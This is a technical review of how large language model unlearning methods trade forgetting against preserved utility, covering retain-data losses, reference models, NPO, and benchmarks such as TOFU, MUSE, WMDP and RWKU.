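# Retain data and reference models in LLM unlearning: how forgetting is traded against preserved utility

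## What unlearning is asked to do and how it is scored

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had been trained without some of its data. Much current work concerns large language models (LLMs). *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for unlearning. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) let people demand the removal of their data, and copyright holders have sued over material in training sets. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) adds a third reason, which is to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer network.

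Unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge from a language model while preserving its other knowledge and abilities. These goals conflict because the model, unlike a database, has no separate record to delete. The parameters that reproduce one author's biography also help the model answer questions about other authors and form grammatical sentences.

### The retrained model as the ideal

The formal problem divides the training data $D$ into a forget set $D_f$, the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set $D_r$, which is all the rest. Running the training procedure $A$ on the retain set alone produces the retrained model, $A(D_r)$. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines exact unlearning as producing this model. Approximate unlearning only has to come close to it. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) defines closeness with two small numbers, ε and δ, that bound the difference between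 the unlearned and retrained models, but notes that most LLM studies offer no such guarantee and rely on benchmark tests.

Retraining is rarely an option because training a large model is slow and expensive. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that exact unlearning also needs access to the entire training set. Removal requests also arrive at different times. Lee and colleagues give the example of two people who request removal 31 days apart when the law allows 30 days for each request. The developer must finish the first removal before the second request arrives, so retraining would take two complete training runs.

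Practical methods adjust the finished model with a short round of further training, known as fine-tuning, so there is no retrained model to measure the result against. For some benchmarks, researchers solve this by inserting the knowledge themselves. They take a base model that has never seen the data, fine-tune one copy on all of it, and fine-tune a second copy on only the retain part. The second copy serves as the retrained model and takes very little compute to produce.

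### The objective, and gradient ascent

Most methods minimise a sum of two terms, which Liu and colleagues set out as a general formula and *Causal Routing for Unlearning* restates:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big]\;+\;\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts; $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response to it. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples from the set written beneath it. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model moves away from its old answers on the forget set. The retain loss $\ell$ is low when the model still gives the right answers on retain data. The weight λ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. If λ is zero, only forgetting counts, and if it is very large, the model hardly changes.

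The formula does not include the retrained model, so a low value does not show that the unlearned model is close to that ideal. $D_r$ formally means all the remaining training data, but in practice the retain loss is computed on only a small part of it. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) observes that models lose retained knowledge especially where that part does not cover it.

The simplest forget loss reverses ordinary training. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps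 that lower this loss. Gradient ascent computes the same loss on a batch of forget examples and steps in the direction that raises it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the original training lowered the loss on both the forget and retain sets, so raising it on the forget set should roughly undo that set's share of the training.

Used alone, gradient ascent eventually makes the model produce gibberish. The loss has no upper limit. It is about 9.2 when the answer's probability is 0.0001 and about 13.8 when it is one in a million, so the procedure has no endpoint. Each step makes the old answer less likely without specifying a replacement, and because the parameters are shared, the damage spreads to ordinary sentences. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse and attribute it to how fast the model diverges from its starting point.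 In their runs, utility quickly fell to zero, while forgetting improved briefly and then worsened.

Lee and colleagues saw this happen quickly. They fine-tuned a model on news articles and then unlearned some of them, stopping at the first epoch (one pass through the forget set) in which the model's score on retain questions fell below the retrained model's 55.0. The score started at 55.2 and was 0.0 when gradient ascent stopped, so it must have fallen from at least 55.0 to 0.0 in a single pass.

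### Two different models called "reference"

Many methods keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before unlearning and compare the changing model with it. Zhang and colleagues call this copy the reference model and keep it strictly separate from the retrained model, which is trained without the forget set and is the result that unlearning tries to reach. The reference model was trained on the forget set and still has all the knowledge in question. One common technique, which *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists among its baselines, uses the reference model as an anchor by keeping the new model's predictions on retain data close to the reference model's.

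The literature uses the term "reference model" inconsistently. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, use it for the model trained only on retain data when they describe their statistical test, and Lee and colleagues do so once when discussing exact unlearning. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, give it two meanings in one passage. They describe the reference model in negative preference optimization (NPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, as trained on the entire dataset, but a few lines later they define it as a model fine-tuned only on the retain set.

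A method anchored to the frozen original model uses only what a developer already has, while one anchored to the retrained model has access to the ideal result during training. A good score for the second kind is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in a real deployment. Readers comparing results need to check which reference model each paper uses.

### TOFU

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) is the benchmark that most directly measures forgetting and preserved utility separately. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors from preset attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions, and write 20 questions and answers about each, for 4,000 pairs in all. Because the authors are fictitious, they could not have appeared in any model's original training data. A model is first fine-tuned on the full set, then must forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors,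 which is 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). The retrained model is the same base model fine-tuned on the remaining authors.

Forget quality is based on the truth ratio. For each question, Maini and colleagues take a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same form. If the question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in, the paraphrase gives historical fiction and one wrong answer gives romance. The truth ratio is the average probability of the wrong answers divided by the probability of the paraphrase, with each probability adjusted for length. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the paraphrase has a probability of 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, which suggests that the model has learned the fact. A model that was never trained on facts about the author should give the paraphrase and the wrong answers more similar probabilities, so its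 ratio should be closer to 1.

TOFU then computes the ratio for every forget question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained model, and compares the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test finds the largest vertical gap between the two sets' cumulative curves. Its p-value, which TOFU calls forget quality, is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. A high value is good because it means the test detects little difference between the two models. For a model fine-tuned on all the authors, before any unlearning, forget quality on the 10 percent split is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The customary threshold is 0.05, which none of the four baseline methods in the paper reached on the 1 percent split.

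A p-value also depends on the number of questions, which makes forget quality hard to compare across splits. When the largest gap is 0.2, the standard approximation for the test gives a p-value of about 0.4 on the smallest split, with 40 questions, and about 0.0000002 on the largest, with 400. The same distance from the retrained model would therefore pass on one split and fail on the other.

Model utility comes from three other question sets at increasing distance from the forgotten authors: the remaining fictitious authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. On each set Maini and colleagues take three measurements:

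- the probability of the correct answer;
- the ROUGE-L recall of the model's own answer, which is the share of the correct answer's words that it reproduces in order;
- the truth ratio, rescaled so that higher is better.

Utility is the harmonic mean of the resulting nine numbers, an average that gives low values more weight. Suppose eight of the nine are 0.8 and the last is 0.1. The ordinary average is about 0.72, but the harmonic mean is 9 / (8/0.8 + 1/0.1) = 9 / (10 + 10) = 0.45, because the one weak number adds as much to the denominator as the other eight together. If the weak number drops to 0.01, utility falls to 0.08 while the ordinary average stays at 0.71. Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that a collapse in one area would lower the score sharply even if the other results were good. However, a score of 0.45 could also come from nine mediocre numbers, so readers need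 to see the components to tell the two cases apart.

### MUSE, WMDP and RWKU

MUSE replaces invented biographies with long real texts, BBC news articles in one version and the Harry Potter books in the other. Lee and colleagues measure forgetting in three ways. They give the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and compare its continuation with the original, ask it questions about the content, and run a membership inference test, which uses the model's loss to estimate whether a text was in the training data. They measure utility by asking questions about the retain set, and repeat this measurement with larger forget sets and with several unlearning requests in a row.

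In MUSE, an unlearned model should ideally match the scores of a model retrained without the forgotten text, which are above zero. On the news articles, the retrained model scored 20.8 for continuing the forgotten text and 33.1 for answering questions about it, presumably because a sensible guess shares words with the true answer. Gradient ascent scored 0.0 on both, which is further from the ideal than a moderate score would be. An unnaturally high loss on a text can also reveal that someone removed it.

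WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues give a total of 4,157 questions, but the subsets that *ICCU* (2026) lists add up to 3,668, so papers may be using different versions. Guessing among the four options gives 25 percent accuracy, and a successful method lowers the model's accuracy towards that level. Papers usually check preserved utility with MMLU, a test of roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, on which accuracy should stay the same. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still uses this scoring. The hazardous knowledge comes from the model's original training, so retraining a model without it for comparison would take a lot of compute.

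*RWKU* (Jin, Cao et al., 2024) uses 200 famous real people as targets and supplies only the target's name and the original model, with no forget or retain data. It tests forgetting with fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and nine kinds of adversarial prompt, such as role play or asking in another language. It tests utility first with neighbour questions, which cover closely related facts. For example, after unlearning Stephen King, a model should no longer name the author of *The Shining* but should still name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. General tests then cover knowledge (again with MMLU), reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency.

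Scores from one of these benchmarks cannot be converted into scores on another. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and, to address this, provides a shared code base that evaluates eight methods on ten metrics.

### Why one score is not enough

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "I don't know" to every question. It would score perfectly on any test of forgetting that looks for the old answers in its output, but it is useless. On TOFU, its ROUGE scores would be close to zero on all three utility sets, which would pull the harmonic mean down too. At the other extreme, the model before unlearning has full utility and has forgotten nothing.

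Real methods can go part of the way towards the first extreme. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions about one person at a time. Averaged over 100 people, the model's score on direct questions about the target fell from 76.4 to 13.4, while its MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 65.7 to 65.4. Two other tests gave much worse results. The model's score on direct questions about neighbouring facts fell from 85.3 to 45.6, and its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences about the target fell only from 85.9 to 72.7.

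## Training on retain data to protect what should stay

Researchers usually protect a model from the damage of gradient ascent by training it on retain data at the same time. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods, notes that two forms of this, gradient difference and training with a KL divergence term, are still widely used as baselines. Methods that train on retain data differ mainly in whether they preserve the correct answers, the original model's predictions or its internal activations.

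### One training step

Each step begins with a batch of forget examples and a batch of retain examples. The training program runs the model on both and computes the forget loss and the retain loss. It then computes the gradient of each loss, which shows how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased. Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, write the combined update as

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\big(\nabla F(\theta_t)+\lambda\,\nabla R(\theta_t)\big)$$

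$F$ is the forget loss, $R$ the retain loss, ∇ the gradient, η the learning rate and $t$ the number of the step.

Suppose that for one parameter the gradient is −3 for the forget loss and +2 for the retain loss. Raising the parameter would help forgetting and harm retention. With the retain loss weighted by λ = 1, the sum is −1, so the parameter rises, but only a third as far as it would without retain data. With λ at 1.5 it doesn't move, and with λ at 2 it falls. The method repeats this calculation for every parameter it trains, often billions.

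The learning rate scales the whole step without changing the balance between the two losses. Maini and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001 and found that a rate ten times smaller hardly changed the model. Some papers use separate rates, η_f for the forgetting loss and η_r for the retention loss. When both losses are applied in the same step, this is the same as setting λ to η_r/η_f.

The ratio of retain to forget batch size controls how much retain data the model trains on for each forget example. If the program averages the loss over each batch, doubling the retain batch leaves its weight unchanged but makes its gradient a better estimate of the gradient over the whole retain set. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) write the losses in *Large Language Model Unlearning* as sums, so doubling the retain batch also roughly doubles its weight. The same λ may therefore protect retained knowledge to different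 degrees in different papers.

In TOFU, Maini and colleagues draw one retain question for each forget question, so the compute required depends only on the size of the forget set. On the 1 percent split, five passes through the 40 forget questions use at most 200 retain questions, so the model trains on no more than about 5 percent of the 3,960 questions it should still be able to answer.

### Cross-entropy on the correct answers

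The simplest retain loss is the ordinary next-token loss, also called cross-entropy, on the correct retain answers. Combined with gradient ascent on the forget set, it gives gradient difference, which Maini and colleagues credit to *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (2022):

$$L_{\text{GD}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

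$$\ell(y\mid x;\theta)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $i$ given the question and the earlier tokens. TOFU's version weights both terms equally (λ = 1).

The forget term still has no lower limit. Suppose the prediction loss is 10 on the forget set and 0.1 on the retain set, for a total of −9.9. If further training raises these losses to 20 and 5, the total falls to −15. The objective has improved, even though the model has lost most of its retained knowledge. Adding retain data slows the collapse that gradient ascent causes, but the collapse can still happen if the retain term has a fixed weight.

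### KL divergence to the frozen model

Another option is to ignore the labelled answers and keep the model's predictions on retain text close to those of the frozen reference model. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the possible next tokens, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k P_k\log\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

Maini and colleagues average it over the positions in each retain text $s$, with $\theta_0$ standing for the frozen parameters:

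$$R_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i=2}^{|s|}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid s_{<i})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid s_{<i})\big)\right]$$

Suppose only three next tokens are possible. The frozen model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the updated model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the frozen model first, the divergence is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085

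The divergence is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. With the updated model first, the terms are −0.1682, 0.1216 and 0.1386, which add up to about 0.092. TOFU and Yao and colleagues put the frozen model first, while *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) puts the updated model first.

The order hardly matters in this example, but it matters a lot when the updated model gives a token almost no probability. If the updated model's probabilities are 0.75, 0.2499 and 0.0001, the divergence is about 0.60 with the frozen model first and about 0.11 with the updated model first. Yao and colleagues put the frozen model first because this forces the updated model to keep some probability on every token that the original model gave a real chance.

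A change to the model can lower the cross-entropy loss while raising the KL divergence. In the first example, suppose the second token is correct, so the frozen model gave the wrong token a higher probability. The updated model has raised the correct token's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, which lowers the cross-entropy from about 1.61 to 1.20. The same change raises the KL loss, so training on that loss pulls the probability back to 0.2. KL training therefore preserves the frozen model's errors and uncertainty along with its knowledge, whereas cross-entropy training keeps pushing the probability of the labelled answer towards 1.

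At the first step of unlearning, the updated and frozen models are identical, so the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero. The KL loss therefore has no effect until forgetting begins to change the model's predictions, whereas cross-entropy has an effect from the start unless the model already gives the retain answers with near certainty.

Yao and colleagues found that cross-entropy on harmless data did not preserve normal behaviour well, and that KL divergence worked best. They tested this on OPT-1.3B, a small model by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) treats the two losses as essentially the same, as limits on how far the parameters may move. That description is loose, since neither loss measures the parameters directly, and training with cross-entropy can move them a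 long way to produce a better answer.

KL divergence also requires more compute or storage, because the developer has to run the frozen model on every retain batch or store its predictions beforehand. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, the frozen copy takes about 14 gigabytes of memory.

### Matching hidden activations with RMU

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark, works on these activations instead of the final predictions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, give its two losses as

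$$F_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\big[\lVert M_\theta(x)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\big],\qquad R_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\big[\lVert M_\theta(x)-M_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

$M_\theta(x)$ is the activations at one chosen layer, $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random vector, and $c$ is a number that sets its length. The double bars with the small 2s mean the squared distance, the sum of the squared differences. If the frozen model's activations on a retain text are (1.0, 2.0) and the updated model's are (1.2, 1.9), the retain loss is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. On hazardous text, the forget loss moves the activations towards the random vector, which carries no useful information for the later layers. This loss is a squared distance and cannot fall below zero, so RMU has an endpoint, unlike gradient ascent.

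Li and colleagues compute both losses at a single layer and update only that layer and the two before it. The later layers don't change, so if the activations at the chosen layer match the frozen model's exactly, the final predictions match too. Updating only three layers also saves memory, which let them apply the method to a model with 34 billion parameters.

An earlier form of the method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), had the same retain loss but a more specific forget target. Li and colleagues prompted the frozen model as a novice and as an expert in, for example, penetration testing, and used the difference between the resulting activations as the direction to push in. On Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, CUT lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 percent and on its cybersecurity questions from 42.9 to 24.9 percent, close to guessing. MMLU accuracy fell only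 from 58.5 to 57.0 percent, though it fell further on the larger Yi-34B, from 72.9 to 69.0 percent. Reisizadeh and colleagues later measured RMU with the random vector on Zephyr-7B and found similar drops, from 63.7 to 31.2 percent on biology and from 58.1 to 57.1 percent on MMLU.

Large losses in a few subjects barely change the MMLU average. CUT preserved accuracy in college biology and college computer science but greatly reduced it in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forgotten material. If two of MMLU's 57 subjects fell by 30 points each and all subjects counted equally, the average would fall by about one point. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes part of the problem with such methods to the forget push, which disturbs activations without distinguishing features that carry hazardous knowledge from those that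 carry harmless knowledge.

### LLMU and random answers

LLMU, the method of Yao and colleagues, adds a third loss to the forget and retain losses:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\epsilon_1\nabla L_{\text{fgt}}-\epsilon_2\nabla L_{\text{rdn}}-\epsilon_3\nabla L_{\text{nor}}$$

$L_{\text{fgt}}$ is gradient ascent on the unwanted answers, and $L_{\text{nor}}$ is the KL retain loss on harmless data. $L_{\text{rdn}}$ is ordinary training on the same unwanted prompts, paired with unrelated answers from the harmless data. For example, a question about how to hurt someone might be paired with a sentence about the population of China. Each of the three ε values sets the strength of one loss.

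The random answers give the model other text to produce in place of the old answer. Yao and colleagues also suggest that training on grammatical sentences, even irrelevant ones, helps the model keep producing coherent text. They tested this by unlearning harmful answers with and without the random-answer loss. On Llama 2 7B, both versions cut the share of harmful replies from 54 percent to 2 percent or less. A separate model rated the quality of replies to harmless questions, with higher scores being better. The original model scored −3.3, compared with −4.3 after unlearning without random answers and −3.4 with them.

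Yao and colleagues also measured how similar the replies to harmless questions were to the original model's, and the results were less favourable. Adding random answers made the replies less similar on two of the three models they tested, including Llama 2 7B. The random-answer loss may therefore preserve the quality of answers better than it preserves the original behaviour. Each score is based on 200 prompts, and Yao and colleagues attribute one surprisingly high quality score to sampling chance.

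LLMU did much worse when Li and colleagues ran it on WMDP as a baseline. Biology accuracy on Zephyr-7B fell only from 65.5 to 59.5 percent, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5 to 45.2 percent and the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.00. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to LLMU, because the forget data consisted of research papers and code documents. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) omits the random-answer loss from its own tests on the grounds that it suits question-and-answer data better.

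### TOFU's baselines from 2024

Maini and colleagues compared four methods under the same conditions on Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. Three use gradient ascent on the forget questions. The fourth, which they call preference optimisation, trains the model to respond to those questions with one of 100 template answers.

| Method | Training on forget questions | Training on retain questions | Frozen copy needed |
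|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the old answer | None | No |
| Gradient difference | Raises the loss on the old answer | Cross-entropy | No |
| KL minimisation | Raises the loss on the old answer | KL divergence | Yes |
| Preference optimisation | Cross-entropy on a template answer | Cross-entropy | No |

Unlearning 1 percent of the authors left utility roughly stable, but most of the evidence of the forgotten data remained. Forget quality never exceeded 0.01 on Llama 2 or 0.001 on Phi-1.5, and doubling the training to ten epochs on Phi-1.5 did not bring any method up to 0.05. At 5 or 10 percent, some versions reached high forget quality, but all four methods greatly reduced utility, and the models with the best forget quality were unusable.

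Part of this loss may come from longer training. Maini and colleagues used five epochs for every split, so forgetting 400 questions took about ten times as many updates as forgetting 40. Because the forget set and the number of updates grew together, we can't tell from their results how much each contributed to the drop in utility.

Retain data helped, since gradient difference, which differs from gradient ascent only in its retain loss, gave better results. However, even when the method used retain data or the frozen model, models often began to produce gibberish on all four question sets after two epochs. For example, a Llama 2 model trained with KL minimisation answered a question about an invented author's career with half a sentence that ended in "running running running".

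The damage was greatest on questions similar to the forgotten ones. When Llama 2 unlearned 5 percent of the authors with gradient difference, its ROUGE score fell sharply on the remaining invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts. The retain loss is meant to protect the remaining invented authors. But with one retain question drawn per forget question, five epochs on this split give at most 1,000 draws from 3,800 retain questions, so the model didn't train on about three-quarters of them during unlearning.

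Gradient difference and preference optimisation were also unstable during training. Utility first dropped steeply as forget quality improved, then recovered as forget quality declined. Maini and colleagues think this happened because training had to balance two competing losses. The result depends partly on when training stops, so a single reported score can make a method look better or worse than it is. These baselines show where the field stood in early 2024. "How much utility is lost in tests from 2025 and 2026" covers newer comparisons, including the JensUn method.

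### Finding and mixing retain data

TOFU provides the exact retain set, which developers often lack in practice. Another company may hold the model's training data, or the data may be too large to search. *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives this lack of access as one reason for doing without retain data.

Yao and colleagues point out that the harmless data need not come from the model's training set, and that with a KL loss the answers need not be correct, since the frozen model supplies the targets. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* describes the ideal substitute for the full retain set as a sample with the same distribution. Even such a sample misses most rare knowledge. If one document in a million contains a particular fact, a random sample of 1,000 documents has about a 0.1 percent chance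 of including it. The fact may survive anyway, because training on related text protects some of what the sample omits, but the retain loss does not directly measure whether it does.

Developers can instead choose retain data close to the forget set, where unlearning does the most damage. Maini and colleagues expect this to work well. Li and colleagues collected harmless biology and computing texts, but found that their method worked better with Wikitext, which contains general Wikipedia articles, because the closer texts risked reteaching the model what it had just unlearned. They accepted the losses in virology and computer security as a result. The section "Why similar answers blur what is forgotten and what is kept" covers which nearby data protects best.

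The format of the retain data matters as well as its subject. Yao and colleagues found that when the forget examples are questions and answers but the retain examples are in another format, such as passages from books, the model can learn to respond to the format alone. It then produces nonsense for anything that looks like a question and responds normally to prose, without having unlearned the subject. They therefore paired harmful questions with harmless questions, and passages from *Harry Potter* with passages from other books.

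Developers must also tune λ, and a value that works well at one point in training may work poorly later, because the size and direction of the gradient it multiplies keep changing. Reisizadeh and colleagues tracked the balance between forgetting and retention while a Llama 2 model unlearned MUSE's news articles, with NPO as the forget loss and cross-entropy as the retain loss. With λ at 1, the combined update kept switching between favouring forgetting and favouring retention, and the same happened at 0.5, 1.5 and 2. Their method removes the part of the retain gradient that works against forgetting, which is a form of gradient projection (see "Changing the update so that forgetting does less damage").

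## Using the frozen original model to limit forgetting

KL training compares the changing model with its frozen copy on retain data. Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares them on the forget examples instead, to measure how much less likely each unwanted answer has become since unlearning began. NPO then makes smaller updates for answers whose probability has already fallen far.

### Why gradient ascent doesn't stop

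Gradient ascent minimises $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability for the whole unwanted answer $y$. This log-probability has no lower limit, which matters more because the gradient stays large even as the answer becomes unlikely.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the unwanted one probability $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a score that training adjusts. Unlearning lowers $\log\sigma(z)$, whose gradient with respect to $z$ is $1-\sigma(z)$. This gradient rises from 0.5 to 0.9999 as the answer's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.0001, so the score falls fastest when the answer is already very unlikely. With a learning rate of 0.1, a thousand steps lower the score from 0 to about −100, although −5 already puts the probability below 1 percent. Zhang and colleagues make the same calculation for a classifier with many classes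 and find that an example the model has already unlearned still contributes a gradient of constant size.

In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the factor $1/p$ in the gradient of $\log p$, which multiplies the gradient of $p$ by 1,000 for a token with a probability of 0.001. They measured the damage at each step as Llama 2 7B unlearned 5 percent of TOFU's author profiles, taking the dot product of the unlearning gradient and the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss separately for forget data and other data. A negative product means the step raises the prediction loss. The product on forget data fell to about −350,000, and the product on other data followed a similar curve on a similar scale. Most of the harm came between steps 20 and 40 of about 60.

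### From preference training to NPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training language models on pairs of answers, one of which people prefer. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, its loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

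$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model's probability, and β is a positive number that controls how quickly the loss levels off. The loss falls as the preferred answer's probability rises relative to the rejected answer's, with each measured against its probability under the frozen model.

*LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data*, by Wang and colleagues, describes a version of DPO for unlearning that treats the old answer as rejected and a template answer as preferred. DPO depends only on the gap between the changes in the two answers' log probabilities. If the template answer's log probability rises by 3 and the old answer's falls by 7, the gap is 10. The gap is also 10 if they fall by 40 and 50, which would leave the model unlikely to give either answer. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, models trained with DPO or on template answers tended to reply "I don't know" to common-sense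 questions as well.

NPO keeps the rejected answer and drops the preferred one. If $r$ is the current probability of the old answer divided by the frozen model's probability, removing the first term inside the brackets leaves

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)\big]=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big],\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

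The constant in front is now 2/β, which only rescales the loss. Because $r^\beta$ is never negative, the loss cannot fall below zero. With NPO, a developer no longer has to write template answers, but *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the model also gets no positive example of what to answer instead.

### How the push fades

The frozen model's probability never changes, so differentiating the loss gives

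$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[W\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

Gradient ascent has the same formula with $W$ fixed at 1. For any single example, then, NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but multiplies the push by a weight that depends on how far the answer has already fallen. With β = 0.1 the numbers are:

| log r | Weight W | NPO loss | Change in the gradient ascent loss |
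|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 1 | 13.9 | 0 |
| −10 | 0.54 | 6.3 | −10 |
| −50 | 0.013 | 0.13 | −50 |

In the last row, NPO's loss has fallen 99 percent of the way to its minimum, and its gradient is about 75 times smaller than that of gradient ascent. These values of log $r$ are less extreme than they look, because $r$ compares the probabilities of whole answers. For an answer of 50 tokens, a log $r$ of −50 means the typical token has 37 percent of its original probability.

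NPO's gradient weight on a forget answer is 1 when the model and its frozen original give the answer equal probability, and it fades only gradually as the model's probability falls below that point. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) therefore describes the loss too narrowly when it says that NPO penalises the model for giving a forget answer a higher probability than the frozen model does.

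β sets how gradual the fading is. With β = 1, the weight is already down to 0.013 when log $r$ is −5, so forgetting may stall early. With β = 0.001, the weight is still 0.975 when log $r$ is −50. As β approaches zero, $r^\beta$ approaches 1 for any fixed $r$, the weight approaches 1, and NPO turns into gradient ascent. The loss itself grows without limit because of the 2/β in front, but Zhang and colleagues show that after subtracting the constant (2/β) log 2, what remains approaches the gradient ascent loss plus a constant.

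The comparison uses fewer computing resources than KL training because NPO needs only one number from the frozen model per forget example. A developer can compute these numbers before training and then unload the frozen model.

### What "exponentially slower" means

Suppose each step of gradient ascent lowers log $r$ by 1, and each step of NPO lowers it by $W$, again with β = 0.1. Gradient ascent brings log $r$ to −10, −50 and −100 after 10, 50 and 100 steps, while NPO needs about 14, 760 and 110,000 steps to reach the same values. NPO never completely stops lowering log $r$, but each further unit takes more steps than the last.

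Zhang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. After $t$ steps, the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to $t$ under gradient ascent and in proportion to roughly the logarithm of $t$ under NPO. They measure distance by how much the model's scores on the forget examples have changed. The proof assumes that:

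- the forget set has no more examples than the model has parameters, and no example's input is a combination of the others;
- the inputs and the initial parameters have bounded size;
- the inputs are nearly orthogonal, so that a step on one forget example hardly changes the scores of the others;
- for NPO, the learning rate is at most 1.

The orthogonality assumption fails badly for language models, since questions about one author share names and phrasing. The theorem also leaves out retain data. It shows that NPO moves away from its starting point more slowly, and Zhang and colleagues infer that utility should collapse more slowly too.

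They tested the inference on an artificial task with 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples. Nearly every method came close to the retrained model on the forget examples within 1,200 steps. After that, gradient ascent kept moving away from the retrained model on the retain examples, even with a retain loss, while NPO and DPO with the same retain loss drifted slowly and then levelled off.

### NPO on TOFU in 2024

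Zhang and colleagues ran NPO on Llama 2 7B with and without a retain loss, for ten epochs with five random seeds. On the 1 percent split, both versions came close to perfect forget quality. With or without retain data, the forget quality of gradient ascent peaked at the sixth update and then dropped sharply. On the 5 percent split, only versions of NPO passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality.

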